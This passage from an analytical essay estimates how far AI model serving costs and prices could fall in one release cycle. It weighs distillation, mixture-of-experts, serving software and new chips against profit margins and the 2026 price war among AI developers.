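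Distillation is cheaper because the flagship already exists. The developer runs the flagship, called the teacher, over a body of text and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the student learns more from each example. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that when the teacher is already trained, a larger share of the budget should go to running the teacher, and a smaller share to training the student, as the budget grows.

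Improving quality is harder than cutting cost. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) compared two distilled models with ordinary models one size up, and neither matched the larger model's quality. The distilled model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.70 on the study's quality measure, against 0.90 for an ordinary model with 7 billion. The distilled model with 7 billion scored 0.78, against 0.99 for an ordinary model with 13 billion. Energy use also fell by less than model size. The smallest model had a seventh of the parameters of the ordinary model it was compared with, but it used 0.27 joules per token instead of 0.68, a 2.5-fold reduction.

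The same study gives a formula for when a good enough student pays for its training:

break-even number of tokens = extra training energy ÷ energy saved per token

Saving 0.41 joules per token would offset even 10 million kilowatt-hours of extra training after about 88 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Google was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms, a rate that would reach 88 trillion in less than a day. For a large developer, the main obstacle is therefore the student's quality rather than the energy needed to train it.

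Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the active parameters. They divide much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google credits this design with reducing computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100. That figure seems to compare the active part of a model with the whole model.

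A comparison with an ordinary "dense" model of the same quality gives a smaller figure. The blog post *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with an older form of the technique, in which a 64-expert model with 370 million active parameters matched a dense model with 1.3 billion. The 64-expert model used 3.5 times fewer active parameters but needed much more memory to hold all its experts.

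Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models made up much of the middle and upper parts of the open-weight price-performance frontier, while dense models did best at the cheapest end. They don't treat this as proof that the design caused the difference, since the mixture-of-experts models in their data are often newer. A developer can switch from dense to mixture-of-experts only once. Later models can activate a smaller fraction of the network, but each gains only the additional savings from that reduction.

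### Serving software

The largest saving in serving comes from batching, which means processing many customers' requests together. Epoch AI's article works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. At each step of output, the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes of the model from memory. That takes 0.87 milliseconds whether the step serves one customer or several hundred. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a batch of B customers takes about as long as the slower of these two processes:

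arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

With one customer, moving data takes 0.87 seconds and the rack produces about 1,150 tokens a second. With 869 customers, moving data and doing the arithmetic take equal time and the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second, so each token costs 580 times less. Serving more customers at once doesn't help after that, because arithmetic becomes the limit.

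Large developers already get the savings from batching. *Entries for July 14, 2026* estimates that the batch needed to run one rack economically is about a thousandth of Gemini's traffic, so any serious provider can fill it. Further savings depend mostly on how fast the developer chooses to serve each user. In one setup in *InferenceX Articles* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, generating each user's tokens ten times faster cut the total output per chip about 30-fold. A developer could lower its costs by serving every user more slowly, but it would then be selling a different level of service.

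Caching helps most with coding agents, which resend a growing conversation at every step. SemiAnalysis replays real coding sessions for one of its tests, and a median of 99.2 percent of their input could in theory come from the cache. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that its software adds new material only at the end of a conversation, because a change near the beginning would make the cached copy of everything after it unusable. A provider that raised its hit rate, the share of input taken from the cache, from 90 to 99 percent would process a tenth as much new input, although its chips would still have to store and read the cached text. OpenAI calls its hit rates high but doesn't state them, so outsiders can't tell how much more it could save this way.

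Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. Poorly designed kernels leave the chip waiting for data. OpenAI reported that better kernels had reduced the total cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20 percent.

Speculative decoding addresses another bottleneck, which is that a model normally needs one full pass through its network for each token of output. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions raise total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Most large providers probably use it already, so a new release would benefit only from improvements to the draft model. OpenAI's improvements raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent.

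A 20 percent cost reduction makes serving 1.25 times cheaper. If the 15 percent gain is separate and applies to the whole bill, the two together make it about 1.44 times cheaper. The real figure may be lower, since speculative decoding speeds up generating output but not processing input. OpenAI also says better load balancing, which spreads requests so that fewer chips sit idle, "dramatically reduced" its costs, but it gives no number.

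Better software can only increase the output of the same model and chips by a limited amount. When Epoch AI checked its calculations against 111 real test runs, the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. For short requests, accounting for these lower speeds reduced the estimated output of a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Perfect software would therefore multiply output by about 1.6 on that workload, and by at most 3.3 on work limited entirely by memory speed.

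Much larger gains are possible while the software for a model or chip is still new. *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold* (Tarre, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its chips ran DeepSeek V4 up to five times more cheaply after about a month of software work. SemiAnalysis recorded a similar gain on an AMD chip running the open-weight model Qwen3.5, where throughput rose from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens a second in three months. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that DeepSeek-R1's throughput on NVIDIA's GB300 system rose 2.77-fold in six months.

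In these cases, engineers were adapting widely shared software to an unfamiliar model or chip. A company that has spent years tuning its own models on the same hardware probably has less to gain. But a new model design can require another round of tuning, which is one technical reason a model's serving cost may keep falling in the months after launch.

### Fewer tokens for the same task

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as success, so that the model takes a more direct path through a task. One way to train for efficiency is to give correct answers less reward when they use more tokens. The software around the model also reduces token use. OpenAI's agents load tool descriptions only when they need them, and by default they accept at most 10,000 tokens from any one tool.

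These savings can be large. Lower token prices explain only part of the fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per task on Agents' Last Exam. The remaining factor of at least 2.4 must come from using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

They can also conflict with savings from smaller models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a model with a tenth of the training computation needed 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, the science exam (1.6 million instead of about 111,000). A developer that replaces a large model with a weaker small one may lose much of the saving to longer answers.

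### New chips

Gundlach and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, new hardware makes serving a model 1.07 times cheaper in three months and 1.14 times cheaper in six.

Tests of particular chips show much bigger steps between generations. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at 59 cents on NVIDIA's H100 and 8.2 cents on the newer GB200, a sevenfold difference. The gap reaches 20-fold when users need very fast output. The GB200 costs more per hour but can serve many more users at once. Raw arithmetic speed accounts for only part of this improvement, because serving also depends on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index by Jason Li that includes all three.

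NVIDIA claims larger gains for its next system, Vera Rubin. In an earlier post, the company claimed up to 10 times the throughput per megawatt for mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* raised that to up to 30 times, with token costs up to 35 times lower than on GB300. These are NVIDIA's own best-case figures, from tests that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed.

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found a much smaller advantage in early results from the cloud company CoreWeave. Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper per token than GB200 at ordinary speeds and 3 times cheaper at high speeds. Its higher cost of ownership ($3.57 per chip-hour against $1.84) offset part of its extra speed. The largest ratio, nearly 8, came from comparing Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. CoreWeave tested only short, single requests, and Ibarra and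 colleagues expect Rubin to do better on long agent sessions, the kind of work NVIDIA chose.

Rubin can also store parameters in about 3 bits each instead of about 4. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, this would reduce the stored size from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. This would be useful if the model stays as accurate.

Even a very good new chip lowers a developer's average cost slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, or 1.36-fold in three months. If one developer's capacity grows at that pace, and new chips supply all the growth, they make up about 26 percent of its capacity after three months. The average cost then falls by a factor of 1.1 if the new chips are 1.5 times cheaper per token, and by a factor of only 1.3 if they are seven times cheaper. The developer could run one model entirely on the new chips, but it would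 then have to run its other models on older ones.

### How much of the past decline was technical

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes of falling prices by comparing open-weight models with the rest of the market. Open-weight prices should stay close to cost, so their decline approximates technical progress. The researchers divide that decline by the improvement in hardware and call the result algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. They attribute any decline that open-weight models don't share to competition. The table applies this method to their figures for models on the price-performance frontier.

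| Test | Total yearly fall | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition math) | 11.7 times | 3.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |

The hardware figure is 1.4 instead of 1.3 because the calculation treats the 30 percent improvement as a 30 percent fall in cost, which makes chips 1.43 times cheaper. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic figures to about 3.5 and 3.6. That difference is small compared with the 90 percent intervals, which run from 1.5 to 6.8 for science and from 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70 percent of the fall in cost for science and half for mathematics.

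The method assumes that open-weight prices are close to costs. A reader of the LessWrong version questioned this, and Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many providers aim for fast responses instead of the lowest cost. They hoped that using the cheapest provider of each model would limit the problem. The result also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those off the frontier, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would predict.

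Google's internal figures suggest a much faster pace. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* reports that the energy used by the median text prompt in its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in 12 months. Model improvements contributed a factor of 23 and better use of machines a factor of 1.4. But energy is only part of the serving cost, and the median prompt doesn't represent a fixed level of capability. If Google moved everyday questions to smaller models, the 33-fold figure would include all of the resulting saving. Even at this rate, the energy per prompt would fall only 2.4-fold in three months and 5.7-fold in six.

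### A worked example for one cycle

If algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the technical trend cuts the cost of serving a model by a factor of about 1.4 in three months and 2 in six. A developer can beat this trend if several savings arrive at once. The next table multiplies plausible gains over three months, excluding any from a smaller model.

| Saving over three months | Cautious | Good | Exceptional |
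|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| New chips, averaged over all capacity | 1.07 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| **Cost per token, total** | **1.3 times** | **1.5 times** | **2.2 times** |
| Fewer tokens per task | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| **Cost per task, total** | **1.4 times** | **2.3 times** | **5.3 times** |
| Still needed for tenfold, per token | 7.8 times | 6.5 times | 4.5 times |
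| Still needed for tenfold, per task | 7.1 times | 4.3 times | 1.9 times |

The "good" software figure combines OpenAI's two gains from July 2026. The "exceptional" software figure assumes that a developer matches the pace of the 2.77-fold gain on GB300. The 2.4-fold saving in tokens comes from GPT-6.2 Astra. The cautious software figure and the two lower token figures are guesses.

None of the columns reaches ten. The rest has to come from a new model that is as good as the old one but much cheaper to run per token. In the good case, the new model must be 4.3 times cheaper to run for the cost per task to fall tenfold, or 6.5 times cheaper for the cost per token to fall tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly two thirds of the fall per task and four fifths of the fall per token. In the exceptional case, a model that costs about half as much to run would make tasks ten times cheaper,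 but only if every other saving went unusually well in the same three months.

The new model would probably have to be even smaller than these factors suggest. The smallest model in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* had a seventh of the parameters but used only 2.5 times less energy per token. Some costs don't depend on the number of parameters. In the Kimi example with 869 customers, about a third of the time spent moving data went to reading the stored context of each conversation, and that share grows as conversations get longer. Small models may also need more tokens.

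On the fixed-capability reading, the developer can use a model from a lower tier, so a tenfold fall is difficult but technically possible. GPT-6.1 Sol came within a factor of about two of that. On the same-tier reading, the new Sol would need to be several times smaller than the old Sol and still better. The flagship reading requires the same of the largest model, but developers have usually used their savings there to increase capability.

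A six-month cycle makes the fixed-capability reading much easier to meet. If the good case happened twice, the combined savings would be a factor of 5.3 per task, and the new model would have to supply only a further factor of 1.9. But better serving software also makes the old model cheaper to run. If the developer passes that saving on before the new release, as OpenAI did with part of Luna's price cut, the release will account for less of the tenfold fall.

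### Models that improve their own serving

OpenAI expects these savings to come faster as its models improve and do more of the engineering. It says GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed production traffic to find overloaded servers, rewrote the kernels, and designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. Engineers also used it to choose server settings for each kind of workload, because there had been too many combinations to test systematically. OpenAI describes this work as part of "a human-led process".

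The 20 and 15 percent gains don't establish that. OpenAI doesn't say how long the work took or what its engineers would have achieved without the model, and it was advertising the model. Kernel tuning is also unusually easy to automate, since a program can time each new version and check its output. SemiAnalysis found that coding agents speed up tuning within known templates but new kinds of optimization still need expert judgment.

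The speed-up would have to be very large to make a tenfold release routine. At 3.2-fold a year, algorithmic progress takes about two years to make serving a model ten times cheaper. Progress would have to run four times faster to do it in six months, and eight times faster to do it in three.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines whether AI research could keep accelerating by using its own results. One condition concerns the returns to research on efficiency:

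efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency, the amount of work AI can do with a fixed amount of computing, grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research input at 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. A ratio above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the supply of AI labor, which is enough to produce the next doubling. Below 1, each round of progress adds less labor than the next round needs. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with the process either speeding up or fading. For it to speed up, AI also has to take over research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

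A ratio slightly above 1 doesn't imply a tenfold improvement in the next release. At 1.07, making AI ten times more efficient takes about 8.6 times as much cumulative research, or two and a half years at the growth rate that Tadepalli uses. It would take 2.5 times as much research at the top of the interval and about 170 times as much at the bottom. Half of the estimate's weight comes from the open-weight price trend that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so it isn't independent evidence. Another of its sources counts only the improvements that help models of any size, and finds a rate of just 0.09 a year.

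Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments. This matters for the next release because training a smaller model of equal ability takes a long run and many outputs from a teacher model. More AI labor can improve the plan for that run, but it doesn't provide the chips, and OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity. Automated engineering is therefore more likely to speed up work on serving software than the training of a smaller model. In the worked example, moving from the cautious software figure to the exceptional one makes serving only 1.4 times cheaper.

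## How much of a price cut is margin and competition

A developer chooses how much of each saving in serving cost to pass on to customers, and when, so the price of a new release can reflect a year of savings or none.

### Why prices jump

The gross margin on serving a model is the share of the price that is left after paying for the computing:

margin = 1 − (serving cost ÷ price)

Suppose a model launches at $5 per million tokens and costs $1 to serve, a margin of 80 percent. Over the next six months, engineers halve the serving cost while the company leaves the price alone, and the margin rises to 90 percent. Then a rival releases an equally good model at $1.25, and the company matches it. The price falls fourfold that day with no change in the serving cost, and the margin drops to 60 percent.

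Anthropic's accounts suggest that developers do hold savings back like this. The company filed an S-1, the prospectus for a stock market listing, in October 2026. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* summarizes a discussion of it among SemiAnalysis' analysts. By their figures, Anthropic's yearly revenue from running models rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million per megawatt of computing capacity within a year. If Anthropic had passed on every saving, revenue per megawatt would have stayed roughly level. Busier chips and a shift to more expensive models probably explain part of the rise, but they seem unlikely to explain all of a nearly fourfold increase.

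Developers also have a reason to set a high price at launch. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A developer that launches at a low price gives up revenue in the months when a model earns the most.

### The July cut to Luna

The fivefold cut to GPT-5.6 Luna came three weeks after the GPT-5.6 models went on general sale. Dividing out OpenAI's two measured savings, from better kernels and more efficient token generation, gives

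5 ÷ (1.25 × 1.15) ≈ 3.5

On a logarithmic scale, the measured savings explain a little under a quarter of the price cut. The remaining factor of 3.5 is some mix of engineering savings that OpenAI didn't quantify, savings from earlier periods, and a lower profit margin.

The calculation is rough because OpenAI reported the kernel saving for Sol, and Luna's may have been larger or smaller. It also leaves out load balancing, for which OpenAI gave no number. If load balancing had halved Luna's serving cost, the unexplained factor would be only 1.7.

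OpenAI credited years of earlier improvements for the cut, but it had set Luna's launch price only a month before. Any improvement already running in June had made Luna cheaper to serve by then, and OpenAI was keeping the difference. For a forecaster, those older savings therefore count as margin, and only engineering from the five weeks between the announcement and the cut counts as a new fall in cost.

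OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent and left Sol's unchanged, although Sol was the model with the reported savings. Luna, Terra and Sol presumably share much of their serving software, so if shared engineering had driven the price changes, their prices should have fallen by similar percentages. Luna may have had savings of its own, for example from moving to different chips, but OpenAI didn't mention any.

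The table tests several margins to show how high Luna's launch margin would have to be for the new price to cover its cost. The lowest, 39 percent, is OpenAI's company-wide gross margin for the first quarter of 2026, as reported by 龙 in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. The last column assumes that unreported engineering made Luna a further 1.5 times cheaper to serve, which is a guess.

| Luna's margin at launch | Margin after the cut, measured savings only | Margin after the cut, with a further 1.5 times |
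|---|---|---|
| 39 percent | Price covers 47 percent of cost | Price covers 71 percent of cost |
| 71 percent | About zero | 33 percent |
| 80 percent | 30 percent | 54 percent |
| 85 percent | 48 percent | 65 percent |
| 90 percent | 65 percent | 77 percent |

With the measured savings alone, Luna needed a launch margin of at least 71 percent to avoid selling at a loss after the price cut. So either Luna launched with a much higher margin than OpenAI's average, OpenAI left out some large savings, or the new price was below cost. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI more than halved the price again with GPT-6 Luna, which would be odd if it were already losing money on every request. The most likely explanation seems to be a high launch margin combined with some unreported engineering savings.

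Repricing an existing model can also account for most of a large price gap between models. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* quotes an observation that Luna, at its highest effort setting, had the same benchmark score as GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, at about a thirteenth of the token price. At launch, Luna was only 2.5 times cheaper than GPT-5.4. The remaining factor of five came from the July price cut on the same model.

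### What rivals were charging

Luna's new price makes more sense next to its competitors' prices than next to OpenAI's reported savings. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026 at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output, and Woolf recalls that it went viral. Its larger model, V4 Pro, cost 43.5 and 87 cents by the time of the Luna cut, according to Tom's Hardware. Here are the average prices per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token:

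| Model | Average price |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $2.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the July cut | $0.45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash at launch | $0.18 |

Luna's price fell from four times that of V4 Pro to 17 percent below it. In September, GPT-6 Luna came within about 15 percent of V4 Flash's launch price. Terra's smaller cut put it below Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, on both input and output. These prices don't prove what OpenAI intended, but a price based on cost would have ended up just below a rival's only by chance.

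If open-weight prices stay close to hardware costs, as Gundlach and colleagues expect, V4 Pro's price also roughly indicates the cost of serving a capable small model. That is consistent with a generous margin in Luna's launch price. It isn't firm evidence, because OpenAI hasn't published Luna's size and DeepSeek may be accepting a thin margin or a loss.

Competition also came from American companies. In mid-July, Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* counted three cheap and competitive releases in eight days, from Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi K3). SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was less than half the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and competitive with it on coding tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reported that Microsoft was openly promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's.

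Customers had begun looking for such alternatives earlier. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes the head of the appliance company Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" for the developers. It also reports an AI consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

### Cuts and counter-cuts

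After the Luna cut, OpenAI and Anthropic took turns. The moves through September come from Woolf's timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Move |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI | Cuts Luna by 80 percent and Terra by 20 percent |
| August 10 | Anthropic | Makes Sonnet 5's temporary launch price permanent |
| August 21 | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Sol by at least a fifth for three months |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Cuts its flagship's cached-input price by 75 percent |
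| September 3 | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Astra at the flagship Fable's input and output prices |
| September 22 | Both | Release Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at lower prices within hours |
| September 29 | OpenAI | Halves Sol's cached-input price, matching Anthropic's ratio of 5 percent of input |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Cuts its flagship's price by a fifth |
| November 17 | OpenAI | Cuts its flagship's price by a fifth, to the same level |

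Woolf reads this as tit for tat, and the matching prices support his reading. Two companies with different models and different mixes of chips are unlikely to have the same serving cost, yet they charged the same for their flagships in September and again in November. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests to many developers' models, found that the average cost of a token had dropped to 43 percent of its April level by October. This 2.3-fold fall reflects all the releases and price cuts together, as well as customers switching models.

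Both companies say their September price cuts pass on savings. Anthropic was more specific, stating that Opus 5.5 needs less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that "its pricing reflects that", but it didn't say how much less. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, gives Anthropic's figure of around 40 percent less to run, which seems to describe the customer's bill. Woolf estimates that the bill fell by 40 to 60 percent, or a factor of 1.7 to 2.5, once the cheaper cached input is included.

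Engineering alone could plausibly explain a twofold price cut. In the worked example for one cycle, a task became 2.3 times cheaper in a good quarter with no change in margin. Anthropic's statement is therefore compatible with the price war, since competition can determine when a company passes on a real saving. Luna's fivefold cut is hard to explain without some sacrifice of profit.

Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, a company that manages business spending, was more concerned, telling Nolan that the price war was making it harder for both developers to profit from AI.

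### What the accounts show about margins

Published margins for the two companies range from 39 to 85 percent, mostly because they count different costs.

| Company and period | Costs counted | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | Cost of revenue, mainly running models | 39 percent |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Running models for customers | 85 percent |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | All computing, including training | 52 percent |
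| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All computing, including training | 42 percent |

SemiAnalysis' analysts use the 85 percent figure, and Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, also takes it from the prospectus. At that margin, Anthropic spends about 15 cents to serve each dollar of sales. The other two Anthropic rows follow from its revenue per dollar of computing. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO* that this ratio rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and notes that the computing costs include training new models.

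Estimates from before the filing were much closer to the lower figures. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) inferred a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cites internal projections of roughly 50 percent, rising toward 77 percent by 2028. The 85 percent margin is the most relevant to how far one model's price could fall, because training costs don't change when a customer sends another request.

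OpenAI's margin looks worse partly because of its customers. Consumer subscriptions made up about 60 percent of its revenue in early 2026, according to 虎嗅网, and SemiAnalysis' analysts say the cost of serving free users lowers its margin. By contrast, Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who pay by usage. OpenAI's margin on metered use is probably well above 39 percent, though these sources don't give the figure.

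OpenAI's margin was up from 33 percent a year earlier but down from 42 percent for 2025 as a whole. All these figures predate the July cuts, which 虎嗅网 thought might reduce the margin further.

Anthropic's third-quarter results are a first measure of what the price war cost it. Sacra, citing the amended prospectus, reports that price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third. Total revenue still grew 47 percent, to $17 billion. Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and adding back the $600 million would raise it only to $1.78. Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. However, the quarter ended on September 30, so it includes only eight or nine days of Opus 5.5 and none of the November cuts.

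### Is any model sold below cost?

OpenAI's losses come from building its next models, and its accounts don't show that it sells current models for less than they cost to run. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports a loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025, based on audited documents. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on serving customers, which left $2.2 billion. It spent $8.6 billion on research and development, including training.

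Tom's Hardware was more skeptical of the July cuts, arguing that AI had not suddenly become cheaper to run, so the lower prices had to come out of margins that might disappear altogether. The claim about costs is too strong, given the documented gains in serving software and chips. The article's claim that OpenAI loses money on subscriptions is more plausible, because subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and a heavy user can easily cost more to serve than they pay.

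There is no good public evidence that any model sold by the token is priced below its serving cost. But nobody can rule it out, because the companies' margins are averages across all their models. Anthropic could sell a small model at a loss and still report an 85 percent margin overall. Temporary promotions are the most likely to be priced below cost, since a company can end them without announcing a price increase.

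### What holds prices up

The computing shortage that Altman described keeps prices up, and it appears in Anthropic's accounts as the $5 billion of short-term computing. Expensive memory chips also keep prices up, because every server has to hold the model and its customers' cached text in memory. Rented capacity can become more expensive too. Tom's Hardware attributed Anthropic's recent profits to a limited, discounted deal on xAI's Colossus data center. That may overstate the deal's effect, but it does show that a margin depends on the price of computing as well as the efficiency of the model.

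Scarcity limits deep cuts in a way that we can estimate. Suppose that a company wants a price cut to leave its gross profit unchanged. If the price falls by a factor of f and serving gets cheaper by a factor of g, then

growth in use needed = margin ÷ (1/f − (1 − margin)/g)

The table starts from Anthropic's 85 percent margin. It uses the 1.5-fold and 2.2-fold savings per token from the "good" and "exceptional" quarters in the worked example of technical savings.

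| Price falls by | Serving gets cheaper by | Use must grow by | Computing must grow by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | None needed |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 1.5 times | 8.5 times | 5.7 times |
| 10 times | 1.5 times | No amount is enough | |
| 10 times | 2.2 times | 27 times | 12 times |

Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity grew 1.36-fold in three months, which is nearly enough to support halving prices but far too little for a tenfold cut. A company can still make such a cut on one small model by taking chips from its other models. Luna did attract heavy use, ranking third by tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in mid-August, according to Sacra. A flagship already uses a large share of the chips, so a cut like Luna's would be much harder there, which counts strongly against the flagship reading.

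Investors are the other restraint on price cuts. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic was preparing to list at a value of $1.8 to $2 trillion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to list in 2027. PitchBook started from a gross margin of 44 percent for Anthropic and calculated that the company's fair value would be 70 to 81 percent lower if that margin fell below 35 percent. A price cut of only 14 percent across all models would push the margin below that level if costs and use stayed the same. PitchBook also expected Anthropic's margin to become the benchmark for OpenAI's offering. OpenAI needs investors' goodwill even more because it expects to use up about $278 billion in cash from 2026 through 2030, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*.

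Long-term computing contracts can keep prices high or push them down. Sacra puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895 billion, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. Tully found that 70 percent of the deals in the original filing, by value, were non-cancellable. While demand exceeds capacity, these commitments give Anthropic a reason to keep prices high. But if demand slows, Anthropic still has to pay for idle chips, so selling the spare capacity at almost any price is better than leaving it unused. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that a slowdown would put heavy pressure on margins.

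Analysts disagree about how close that is. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks the third quarter's slower growth could mean that demand for products like Claude Code is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period of weaker models and expects growth to pick up and Anthropic to need still more computing power. A forecaster who agrees with Williams should consider a deep price cut more likely.

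### How much margin is left

The largest price cut that a company can make from margin alone, before it sells below serving cost, is

1 ÷ (1 − margin)

Selling at cost would cut prices by a factor of 1.6 at OpenAI's company-wide margin of 39 percent and 6.7 at Anthropic's 85 percent. A tenfold cut made this way requires a margin of 90 percent, the level that the investor Gavin Baker used in Big Technology to describe a world with only two or three dominant developers.

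However, the price reductions from lower margins and better engineering multiply. If Anthropic also made serving 1.5 times cheaper in a good quarter, it could cut its average price tenfold and just break even on serving. That would leave nothing for training, research or salaries, so this is an upper limit rather than a likely price cut. On the fixed-capability and same-tier readings, a developer might accept break-even pricing for one small model, because it can afford to lose that model's profits.

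The company with the most margin may have the least reason to cut prices. SemiAnalysis' analysts expect the developer with the best model to keep a premium price and the second-place developer, which they think is OpenAI, to compete on price. OpenAI has made the largest price cuts of 2026, which fits their view. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was struggling in the third quarter, partly because Astra was impressive, so the roles can change with a single release.

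Luna shows why a company can't repeat a price cut made from margin. Suppose Luna launched with an 85 percent margin, at a price 6.7 times its serving cost. After the July cut and the two measured savings, the price would have been 1.9 times the cost. GPT-6 Luna's price was another 2.3 times lower, so the new model would have had to be about 1.2 times cheaper to serve to break even. If it was no cheaper than that, OpenAI has no margin left, and any further cut has to come from engineering.

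OpenAI could rebuild the margin by holding its prices steady while its costs fall. If technical progress keeps cutting costs about fourfold a year, recovering the factor of 3.5 that it gave up in July would take 10 or 11 months. Rivals would also have to refrain from undercutting it during that time, and DeepSeek already sells at about the same price.

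## Whether cheaper tokens mean cheaper and better work

Halving the price per token halves a customer's bill only if the new model uses as many tokens as the old one, in the same proportions of input, cached input and output. In practice, the price per task often changes by a different factor than the list price per token, and sometimes in the opposite direction. It is no easier to check whether a model is better, because the ranking of two models can change with the test, the settings and the software around them.

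### From the price of a token to the price of a task

GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the difference in cost per task depended on the kind of work. On the Coding Agent Index, which tests multi-step programming jobs, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol. A task cost about the same with either model, and Astra scored 2 points higher. On the broader Intelligence Index, Astra used only about 10 percent fewer output tokens and cost 75 percent more per task, and the two models tied at 61.

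One likely reason for the difference is that agents resend the conversation at every step. A model that finishes in fewer steps saves both the output and the resent input of each step it skips. Tests made up of single questions don't show this saving because each question takes only one step.

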